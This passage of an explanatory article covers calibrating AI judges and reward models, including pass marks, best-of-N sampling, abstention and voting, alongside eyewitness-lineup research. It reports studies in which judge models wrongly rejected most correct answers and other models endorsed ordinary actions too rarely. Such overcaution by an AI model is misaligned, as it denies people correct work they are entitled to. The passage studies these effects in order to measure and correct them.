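The judge is equally good in every row. The 23% row is close to the coverage that Vaidya and colleagues measured on their harder problems. If a developer tests a judge at 50% coverage and then uses it on much harder questions, the share of its acceptances that are correct could fall from four in five to one in three.

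Calculating with odds gives the same result. The judge is 4.5 times as likely to accept a candidate when a correct answer is present as when it is absent (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Multiplying 4.5 by the odds that a correct answer is present gives the odds that an acceptance is correct. At 50% coverage, the odds are 4.5 × 1 = 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. At 10% coverage, they are 4.5 × 1/9 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

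The judge should therefore be stricter when coverage is low. The evidence should favour a correct answer by a ratio of at least

(C ÷ V) × (share of absent sets ÷ share of present sets)

With V = 1 and C = 4, the required ratio is 4 at 50% coverage and 36 at 10%. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(ratio) / d′, where d′ is 2.12 for the judge above. The next table compares the judge's original criterion, −0.22, with the best one for each case.

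| Scoring | Coverage | Best c | Accepts, answer present | Accepts, answer absent | Points per 1,000 questions: original c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 4, C = 1 | 50% | −0.65 | 96% | 34% | 1,700 | 1,743 |
| V = 4, C = 1 | 10% | 0.38 | 75% | 7% | 180 | 234 |
| V = 1, C = 4 | 50% | 0.65 | 66% | 4% | 50 | 243 |
| V = 1, C = 4 | 10% | 1.69 | 27% | 0.3% | −630 | 16 |

In the third row, the original criterion is too lenient even though 82% of its acceptances are correct and the standard is 80%. The 82% is an average, and the weaker acceptances fall below 80%. Rejecting them raises the score almost fivefold. In the last row, the system avoids a heavy loss only by rejecting nearly three quarters of the correct answers it receives, so a developer would gain more from improving the generator than from adjusting the pass mark.

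### Evidence before a lineup

The same arithmetic applies to police lineups. In the experiment tabulated in the first section, witnesses picked a guilty suspect 64% of the time and an innocent one about 7% of the time. At those rates, if 80% of the police's suspects are guilty, a suspect whom a witness picks is 97% likely to be guilty. That probability falls to 84% if 35% of suspects are guilty, the share Wixted and Mickes estimated for Houston, and to 51% if 10% are.

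*Eyewitness identification* (Wells, Yang and Smalarz, 2015) treats an identification as a problem in Bayesian reasoning, in which a witness's choice updates an earlier probability of guilt. The police influence that earlier probability when they decide whom to put in a lineup. If they hold lineups on a hunch, many of their suspects will be innocent, and even good witnesses will produce unreliable identifications.

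In 2020, six eyewitness researchers writing for the American Psychology-Law Society recommended that police have evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup. This was one of five additions to the society's 1998 recommendations, which focused on how to run the lineup itself.

The recommendation also applies to candidate answers, even if models don't resemble witnesses, because the calculation is the same. A developer can use questions with known answers to measure coverage for each type of question. If coverage is very low for a type, the developer can send those questions to a stronger generator or a person instead of the judge.

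Police have a further reason to hold back from running a lineup, since it exposes an innocent suspect to a risk that person would not otherwise face. Wrong answers cannot be harmed this way, so a developer can run the judge on doubtful sets too, provided the standard is strict enough.

### Telling the judge how often answers are wrong

A developer might try to make the judge stricter by stating in the prompt that, for example, only one set of candidates in ten contains a correct answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how language models respond to this kind of information on a different task. Six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, after the prompt told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

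An ideal observer who is told 80% instead of 20% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The table converts the average shifts Laubrock measured into probabilities for a text that would otherwise look equally likely to be human or AI.

| | Shift in log-odds | Probability of "AI" when told 20% | When told 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
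| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 20% | 80% |
| Base models, smallest shift | 0.18 | 48% | 52% |
| Base models, largest shift | 1.40 | 33% | 67% |
| Post-trained models, smallest shift | 1.21 | 35% | 65% |
| Post-trained models, largest shift | 10.93 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Base models, which have had no training as assistants, all adjusted too little to the stated share. After that training, five of the six adjusted too much, shifting 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B also fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt named the human share first instead of the AI share.

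Changing the stated share moved the criterion in the direction that signal detection theory predicts in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt stated. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. Many models were close to chance at the task, and none was choosing among candidates, so the sizes of the shifts may not apply to a judge. But the variation between models is a good reason not to rely on the judge to make the adjustment.

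The developer can adjust for coverage outside the prompt. Suppose answers with a certain score were correct 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, in a test with 50% coverage. If coverage in use is 10%, the odds shrink by a factor of nine to 4 to 9, and such an answer is only 31% likely to be correct. This assumes that scores are distributed the same way as in the test, both for sets with a correct answer and for sets without one, which is worth checking when the new questions are harder.

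### Prompts that make a judge stricter by accident

Other changes to a prompt can move the criterion unintentionally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and a set of customer reviews. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one requirement, and when it broke one, the models were always given a review that revealed the fault. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, ranging from a brief summary to a detailed walkthrough.

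The judges rejected more of the correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed, while catching at least 99% of the faulty ones at every level of detail. In the most affected model, wrong rejections rose from 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrong rejection by about 44%, though two Claude models barely changed.

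Part of the cause was that the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described, a problem cited in about 60% of the wrong rejections. Adding labels removed this complaint and many of the wrong rejections, but the affected models still became stricter as the accounts grew longer.

A test that measured only how many faults a judge catches would give a nearly perfect score to the model that rejects 96% of correct answers. The faults were also easy to find, so the experiment can't show whether a long account would make a judge miss a subtler error.

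Some of a judge's strictness comes from the model itself. Dong and colleagues measured how readily 44 open models endorse an action, using questions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 endorsed actions too rarely. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one endorsed actions too rarely and the other too often. Updating a judge to a new release may therefore change its standard even if the prompt stays the same.

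They also showed that the criterion can shift with little change in sensitivity. They shifted it by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations, then trained copies of four models to imitate the shifted versions. The copies acted more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct labels had a larger effect, raising accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, but it changed both the criterion and sensitivity, and the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

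Moving the criterion helps only if it moves in the right direction. Dong and colleagues tested five models on five benchmarks. When they pushed the models towards acting, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. When they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, it fell in only one combination. Where the benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked about as well. So fifty labelled sets of candidates may be enough to correct a judge that is clearly too strict or too lenient, without retraining.

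Some models seem strict because they favor the word "No". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that this bias explained most of the reluctance in four of them. A developer can check a judge for the same bias by asking both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?"

### Labellers who may reject every answer

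All these adjustments are made after training. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) instead builds the standard into the reward model through its training labels. Labellers comparing two answers usually have to choose the better one, but Rho and Lee also let them reject both.

The method comes from economists' models of consumer choice, where a shopper may leave without buying anything. Each answer has a reward, and the labeller's perception of it varies randomly. The labeller picks whichever option seems best at that moment. Rho and Lee fix the reward of rejecting at zero, which gives these probabilities for two answers with rewards R₁ and R₂:

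P(choose answer 1) = exp(R₁) ÷ [1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

P(reject both) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the contribution of the reject option. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves exp(R₁), so an answer's reward is the log-odds that a labeller would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive reward means the answer is acceptable, and a negative one means it isn't.

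The table shows two pairs of answers with the same gap in reward.

| Rewards | Choose the first | Choose the second | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

Ordinary comparisons reflect only the gap, so they can't tell the two pairs apart. The rejections supply the missing information.

A reward of zero doesn't mean the same quality on every question. The model learns each answer's reward relative to what labellers would tolerate for that question, and they may expect more of a factual answer than of a poem. The model also learns only what labellers accept, so if they can't spot a wrong answer, they will choose it and the model will learn a positive reward for it.

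Rho and Lee warn against discarding some of the rejections to balance the data when labellers reject most pairs. Suppose labellers reject both answers 60% of the time and choose each answer 20% of the time. Discarding rejections until all three options are equally common raises every learned reward by ln 3, or about 1.1, so an answer with a true reward of −1 would pass. Rho and Lee recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the generator needs more training.

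### A pass mark that rises with the number of answers

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier then scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and any continuation that scored above zero counted as acceptable.

The training labels came from a program that simulated human labellers. It added random noise to the classifier's scores and picked whichever of the three options then scored highest. The noise was large compared with the scores, so by the formula above, a simulated labeller shown two continuations with the worst possible score would reject both only 58% of the time. The reward model learned from 10,000 such choices.

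Rho and Lee first used best-of-N with a pass mark of zero. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen continuation improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210 because the larger pool gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad continuation. (They report 1,000 test prompts, but their detailed counts add up to 2,000, which would mean false acceptances rose from about 5% to 10.5% of prompts.)

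To counter this, they raised the pass mark with N. They wanted the chance that anything passes on a hard prompt to stay the same however many answers the generator writes. Let F(r) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score r or less. One answer falls short of the zero mark with probability F(0). If the scores are independent, N answers all fall short of a mark τ with probability F(τ)^N. Setting the two equal and solving for τ gives

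τ_N = max{F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)), 0}

where F⁻¹ turns a share back into a score. The maximum keeps the pass mark from falling below zero. In the experiment, it was 0.260 for four answers, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

The system generated 16 continuations and accepted the best if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more and accepted the best of all 32 if it scored above 0.748. The table compares this procedure with a single batch of 32 and a pass mark of zero.

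| | One batch of 32, pass mark zero | Two batches of 16, rising pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Good answer rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Bad answer accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Bad answer rejected | 177 | 336 |

The rising pass mark cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, and the share of acceptances that were correct rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Rho and Lee call the loss of quality marginal because the average sentiment score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the system rejected 548 good continuations, up from 74, so the share of good ones it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

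The stricter system avoided 147 false acceptances but lost 486 correct ones, or 3.3 for each error avoided. Under the cost rule, it is better only if the harm of a false acceptance (C) is more than 3.3 times the value of a correct one (V). With V = 4 and C = 1, the stricter system scores 4,149 points and the lenient system scores 5,946. With V = 1 and C = 4, the stricter system wins narrowly, by 801 to 699.

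Ordinary best-of-32, with no pass mark, would have returned all 387 bad winners. Even a pass mark of zero stopped 177 of them, though it also rejected 74 good ones. Rho and Lee also used a zero mark with the two batches, to save time rather than prevent errors. Average running time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false acceptances rose slightly, from 210 to 225.

The way they chose hard prompts weakens the guarantee behind the formula. They generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and called a prompt hard if significantly fewer than 5% of its answers scored above zero, meaning at most one of the 150. But those scores came from the reward model being tested. If it wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, prompts that produce many such answers won't count as hard, and their scores won't raise the pass mark. A developer could avoid this by choosing the hard prompts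 from a set with known answers.

The formula also relies on very rare scores. If 0.5% of answers to hard prompts score above zero, the mark for 32 answers is a score that only about one in 6,400 answers to hard prompts exceeds. A developer needs many thousands of scored answers to estimate that mark reliably. Because the system checks twice, the chance that at least one answer passes on a hard prompt is also about one and a half times the intended figure.

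The experiment shows that the method can work when simulated labellers follow the choice model used in the training formula and "acceptable" means positive in tone. Real labellers will follow that model less closely, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem may be much harder to recognise than a negative film review. Nobody has yet shown that the 70% reduction would hold for answers that can be right or wrong.

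### Other training data with a reject label

Some human labellers have already had a reject option. According to Rho and Lee, HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of comparisons between answers, includes the label "Neither response is valid". Its creators removed the pairs with this label before training. A developer with similar data could keep the pairs and train on them with the formula above.

If a labeller rejects both answers, both are presumably unacceptable. But if the labeller chooses one, the developer learns that the chosen answer was acceptable, not whether the other one was. Separate verdicts on the two answers would give the developer more information but require more labelling.

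Another approach is to make abstention one of the answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. In half of their test cases, they replaced that passage and everything else on the same topic with unrelated or misleading passages. This resembles Wells's removal of the culprit's photograph, except that it removes the supporting evidence rather than the correct answer.

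Four language models then answered each question from the passages supplied. An attempted answer ranked above an abstention when the supporting passage was present, and below it when the passage was missing. Both kinds of case matter because a model trained only on cases with the passage missing would learn to prefer abstention everywhere.

With such a reward model, the developer can add an abstention, such as "The passages do not answer this question", as another candidate. Best-of-N then returns the abstention whenever it scores highest. Its score serves as a pass mark that can differ from question to question, so the model doesn't need a fixed zero.

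Before this training, the models Franzone and colleagues tested did only slightly better than chance on a general benchmark that included choices between answering and abstaining. The best combination of training data improved accuracy on the legal pairs by up to 25.6 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 16.2 points on questions about US housing law, which is some evidence that the models had learned more than the vocabulary of one legal text.

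Differences in answer length nearly invalidated the comparison, because many of the reward scores were sums of the log-probabilities of an answer's words. Each extra word lowers the sum, so a one-line abstention can score higher than a long answer just by being short. For their legal benchmark, Franzone and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities instead of summing them and added training pairs with more balanced lengths, which substantially improved the results.

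A model trained on these data learns to check whether the passages support an answer, which isn't quite the same as checking whether the answer is correct. When the passage was missing, the data ranked abstention above even a correct answer that a model had remembered from training. That ranking may suit a law firm, but it would lower a quiz system's score. The accuracy figures also measure only preferences within pairs, so a developer would still need a paired test to measure how many correct answers the system would reject.

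Public benchmarks offer little help with such a test. In five of the six parts of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), every set of four answers contains an acceptable one, and the reward model only has to rank it first. The sixth part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. This is closer to what a pass mark needs, but it applies only within each question, so a reward model that meets it may still need a different pass mark for every question.

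### Requiring evidence before the judge's choice counts

A standard can also be based on something other than the judge's score. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) let a judge overrule the most common answer only with evidence. For questions with supporting documents, an answer counts as certified if its exact words appear in them.

1. If the judge's choice is certified and the most common answer isn't, return the judge's choice.
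2. If neither is certified, but a separate attempt to solve the question gives a certified answer, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, return the most common answer.

The rule was developed on 120 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from more than one document. It was then tested without further changes on 30 new questions, each with four candidate answers.

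| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 10.0% |
| Evidence rule | 26.7% |

On its own, the judge did worse than always returning the first candidate. Under the evidence rule, the system kept the most common answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on four, and used the separate attempt on four. None of these eight changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That could happen only if the correct common answer were missing from the documents and a wrong answer from the judge or the separate attempt appeared in them.

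With 30 questions, the rule's advantage over the most common answer is only two correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. On a test of 300 questions, the rule was right 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the most common answer and 15.7% for the judge.

Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the limits on what the judge may overrule. But their system, unlike the other methods, also had the separate attempt at each question, which could be correct when every candidate was wrong. In their test on school mathematics, the rule returned the separate attempt if a consistency check gave a usable result and the most common answer if not, without using the judge's preference. Some of the gain therefore probably came from better coverage.

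The certificate rejects a correct answer phrased differently from the documents, and it accepts a wrong answer that appears in them, such as the name of the wrong city. Zhang and colleagues chose exact matching because it takes little computation and is hard for a persuasive but unsupported answer to pass.

The rule never rejects a whole set, because it returns the most common answer when nothing is certified. On the 30 questions, the system was still wrong 22 times. A developer could change the rule so that the system returns the most common answer only if that answer is also certified, and otherwise declines to answer. That would set a standard that every candidate can fail, based on evidence from outside the comparison. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this version, so we don't know how many correct answers it would reject. It would probably reject too many on questions whose answers can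 be worded in many ways, because it relies on exact matching.

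## Using confidence and repeated verdicts

A system could also base its standard on the judge's confidence, or on whether the judge reaches the same verdict several times. Courts have long had to decide whether to rely on a witness's confidence, and psychologists changed their answer to that question after they found a better way to measure confidence.

### Confidence at the first lineup

Several US courts discourage juries from relying on a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this advice is right for confidence stated at trial but wrong for confidence stated at a first, properly run lineup. They set five conditions for such a lineup: there is only one suspect, the fillers don't make the suspect stand out, the witness is warned that the culprit may be absent, the administrator doesn't know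 who the suspect is, and the witness states a level of confidence when making the identification.

Earlier researchers mostly calculated the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which averaged 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. A correlation can be modest even when confidence tracks accuracy closely, because it also depends on how many witnesses choose each level of confidence. A court needs to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right. Wixted and Wells reanalysed three older experiments in which the correlation averaged only 0.37. Even so, 61% of suspect identifications were correct at the lowest level of confidence and 97% at the highest.

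*Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) gives similar estimates for real crimes, based on 348 Houston police lineups run by officers who didn't know which member was the suspect. The table combines the counts with estimates of how many identifications of the suspect were correct.

| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Correct suspect picks, if 50% of suspects are guilty | If 35% are guilty |
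|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% | 96% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% | 84% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% | 53% |

The estimates are based on the number of filler picks. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guesses will pick a filler five times as often as the suspect. The 54 low-confidence filler picks therefore imply that about 11 of the 15 low-confidence suspect picks were guesses. The 17 high-confidence filler picks imply only about three guesses among the 71 high-confidence suspect picks. Some guesses land on a guilty suspect by luck, so the estimates also depend on how many suspects are guilty. Wixted and colleagues assumed that 50% were guilty for this calculation. The last column shows the results of their formulas with 35%, which they estimated with a signal detection model.

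The formulas have as many unknowns as data points, so nobody can test how well they fit. But Wixted and Mickes found about the same accuracy at high confidence, 97%, across all 6,230 participants in the laboratory experiment from the first section.

### How feedback spoils it

Remarks such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raise witnesses' confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis that Wixted and Wells cite. Such remarks have less effect on witnesses who were right, so they weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. The experiments asked witnesses how confident they had been before the remark, and they recalled more confidence than they had felt.

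This happened to Jennifer Thompson, who identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. She hesitated over the photographs for nearly five minutes before telling the police, "I think this is the guy." After they encouraged her, she became certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she looked at the photographs.

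An administrator can influence a witness's confidence without meaning to. In one experiment, researchers gave administrators a script and led some to believe the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident, though the culprit was never in the lineup. Every administrator denied giving any feedback.

### How often the conditions hold

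In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that confidence at a first lineup can be useful but think that some researchers overstate its value. One argument for trusting this early confidence is that witnesses in DNA exoneration cases were usually unsure at first. They reply that the records can't show this. Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 such cases. Witnesses testified in 34 of them that they had been uncertain at first, and the whole identification procedure was recorded in only four.

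A witness's memory can also change before the first lineup, for example if the witness sees the suspect's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook, and no lineup procedure can undo that. Some witnesses are poor judges of their own memory. People who were weak at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they expressed 100% confidence.

Poor viewing conditions are another problem, though witnesses partly allow for them by being confident less often. In the laboratory study that Wixted and Mickes analysed, 33% of participants made a high-confidence suspect identification after seeing the person from 10 feet, compared with fewer than 3% at 210 feet. At 210 feet, 89% of those high-confidence identifications were still correct. In a different experiment, participants at the longest distance could barely tell faces apart, and 63% of their high-confidence identifications were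 correct, though there were only 19 of them.

Police forces often don't meet the five conditions. Wixted and Wells report that no US jurisdiction used double-blind lineups as recently as 2001, and that many still hadn't adopted the full set of procedures in 2017. They therefore limit their claim about high confidence to lineups that meet the conditions. They consider low confidence a warning under any procedure, and Berkowitz and colleagues broadly agree.

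### Three ways to measure a judge's confidence

A developer can ask a judge to state how confident it is, read the probability the model gave its verdict token, or run the judge several times and count how often the verdicts agree. These measures can differ a great deal. A stated confidence is more generated text and needn't match the token probability.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to measure the confidence of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and human ratings determined the right answer. On one collection of queries, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

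The small difference doesn't show whether confidence is useful, for the same reason that a modest correlation didn't show this for witnesses. Suppose Gemma's confidence were always either 0.99 or 0.90. Given those averages and its accuracy of 89.5%, about 91% of its verdicts at 0.99 would be right, compared with about 78% at 0.90. Confidence would help a little, but much less than it did in Houston.

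Agreement between the two orders was more informative. The averages above include only pairs on which Gemma chose the same passage in both orders. It reversed its choice on 44% of pairs, so it must have been wrong once on each of them. A single run in a random order would therefore have been right about 72% of the time. Keeping only the consistent verdicts raises accuracy to 89.5% but leaves 44% of pairs without a verdict. Across all the models and both collections, 85% to 93% of consistent verdicts were right. Token probabilities were a poor guide to the reversals, since confidence was above 0.95 in both orders on about three quarters of the reversed pairs.

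A judge's confidence can help identify answer-absent sets only if it drops when even the best candidate is wrong. The closest result from Yu and colleagues comes from passages graded one at a time. On the same collection, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly rated a passage as relevant and 0.989 when it incorrectly rated one as relevant. Two experiments from earlier sections did remove the correct answer. Jev's probability for None was useful with a tuned cut-off, but Kim and Jung's models gained little from an instruction to abstain when unsure. None of these tests measured stated confidence.

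A developer can check any of the three measures on paired sets by grouping a judge's acceptances by confidence and counting how many are correct at each level. Rejections need a separate count. Wixted and Wells found that confidence predicted accuracy much less well for witnesses who rejected the lineup than for those who picked someone.

### Why witnesses get only one test

In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, Wixted, Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett (2021) add to the five conditions a recommendation to avoid repeating identification procedures with the same witness and suspect. The witness remembers faces from the first lineup, so a suspect who appears again in a second lineup or in court will seem familiar even if he is innocent, and the witness may take that familiarity as a sign of guilt. Wixted told Medical Xpress (2021) that once a memory has been altered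 in this way, "there is no way to decontaminate it."

The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes the case of a man named Flores. A witness rejected the lineup, which was evidence that Flores was innocent. By the trial, she was certain he was the man she had seen. Her testimony helped persuade the jury to convict him, and he was still on death row when the article appeared.

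### Regenerating until the judge accepts

Repeated testing can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer, even when the judge model starts each test with no memory of earlier ones and so can't find the answer familiar. Some systems generate an answer, have a judge check it, and try again after each rejection. Every new wrong answer gives the judge another chance to accept one by mistake, and the process stops as soon as it does.

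Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for where this leads. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

pτ ÷ [pτ + (1 − p)f]

With more attempts, the judge is more likely to accept something, but this share doesn't improve. The judge in the table accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

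| Chance that each answer is correct | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 90% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 8% |
| 0% | 10 | 0% |

The number of attempts is therefore a clue to whether the accepted answer is correct. Suppose half the questions are like those in the first row and half are like those in the third. An answer accepted on the first attempt is 75% likely to be correct. That falls to 34% on the fifth attempt and 10% on the tenth, because most of the questions still unanswered by then are hard. A developer can limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each rejection.

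Asking the judge again about an answer it has rejected is even worse. A wrong answer with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and count every verdict.

The false-acceptance rate also needs to be remeasured whenever the generator changes. Iyengar found that the basic tests for a set of programming problems passed 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Better models wrote fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those programs passed the tests.

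Earlier verdicts left in the judge's prompt may act like the feedback that witnesses receive. If the prompt shows four rejections, the judge might apply a looser standard to the fifth answer, or reject it to match the earlier verdicts. This is only an analogy, but the effect is easy to test by judging the same answers with and without the earlier verdicts. A fresh run, with no earlier verdicts in the prompt, avoids the problem.

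### A vote that helps the wrong answer

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a judge would remove most of its errors if they were independent, but a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again. Iyengar models this with a probability of acceptance, q, that varies between candidates. Runs on the same candidate are independent given q. A majority vote therefore passes candidates with q above one half more often than a single run would, and those with q below one half less often.

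In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of generated answers are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of these correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive (q = 0.75) and 40% are weak (q = 0.05).

| | One run | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wrong answer passes | 75% | 84% | 95% |
| Weak wrong answer passes | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
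| All wrong answers that pass | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 56% | 54% | 51% |

With three runs, a persuasive answer passes if the judge accepts it in all three (0.75³ = 0.42) or in exactly two (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42), a total chance of 84%. If every wrong answer had the same 47% chance of being accepted in each run, a majority vote over nine runs would lower the share of wrong answers that pass to about 43%. The vote instead raises it to 57% because most of the wrong answers are persuasive.

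Voting can still raise the share of accepted answers that are correct if it accepts enough additional correct answers. If every correct answer has q = 0.6, a very large vote accepts all of them instead of 60%. The share then rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers pass. Voting lowers the share only when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

Iyengar found both patterns in published verdicts from eight language-model judges, counting each call to a randomly chosen judge as one run. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine runs instead of a single run raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the system's final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level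 science questions, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised correct acceptances by 7%. With 64 answers per question, final accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points.

A developer can find out which pattern applies by running the judge about ten times on each of a few hundred answers known to be right or wrong. If many wrong answers pass most of the time, adding votes will make the verdicts less accurate or waste computation.

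### When agreement is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that when witnesses all identify the same suspect, adding more witnesses who agree can, beyond a certain number, lower the probability that the suspect is guilty.

They took their error rates from the experiment by Foster and colleagues. In a fair lineup, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then assumed a 1% chance that the procedure is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, in which case every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether he is guilty or not. Before any identification, the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. If n witnesses all pick him, the probability of guilt is G ÷ (G + I), where

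G = 0.495 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ

I = 0.495 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |

The probability of guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would rarely all identify even a guilty man in a fair lineup, because each of them misses him nearly half the time. Agreement among all ten therefore suggests that the procedure was biased, and identifications from a biased procedure are not evidence of guilt. As more witnesses agree, the probability falls back towards the original 50% but not below it.

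Under the same assumptions, four identifications and one refusal give a 97% probability of guilt, compared with 88% for five identifications, because the refusal is evidence against bias. Gunn and colleagues point to an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned.

The result assumes that witnesses are independent apart from the shared bias, and that the bias affects all of them and is as strong for innocent suspects as for guilty ones. If a biased lineup still favoured guilty suspects slightly, enough witnesses would eventually raise the probability again. The 1% and the 90% are also assumed rather than measured.

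A mistake that similar judges all tend to miss is the panel's counterpart of a biased lineup. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. One in ten wrong answers contains a misconception the judges share, and each judge accepts these answers 95% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. The middle column shows what a developer would calculate from the judges' average false-acceptance rate, 27.5%, by assuming that their errors are independent.

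| Judges, all accepting | Correct, if errors were independent | Correct, with the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The small decline after three judges occurs only because the judges accept the shared mistake slightly more often than they accept correct answers. The limit of about 89% matters more, because a developer who assumed that the judges erred independently would think five judges had almost eliminated the risk, when about one unanimous acceptance in eight would be wrong.

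A check with different weaknesses can raise that limit, though adding similar judges can't. If a test accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, whether or not they contain the shared misconception, an answer that the test and three judges all accept is about 99% likely to be correct.
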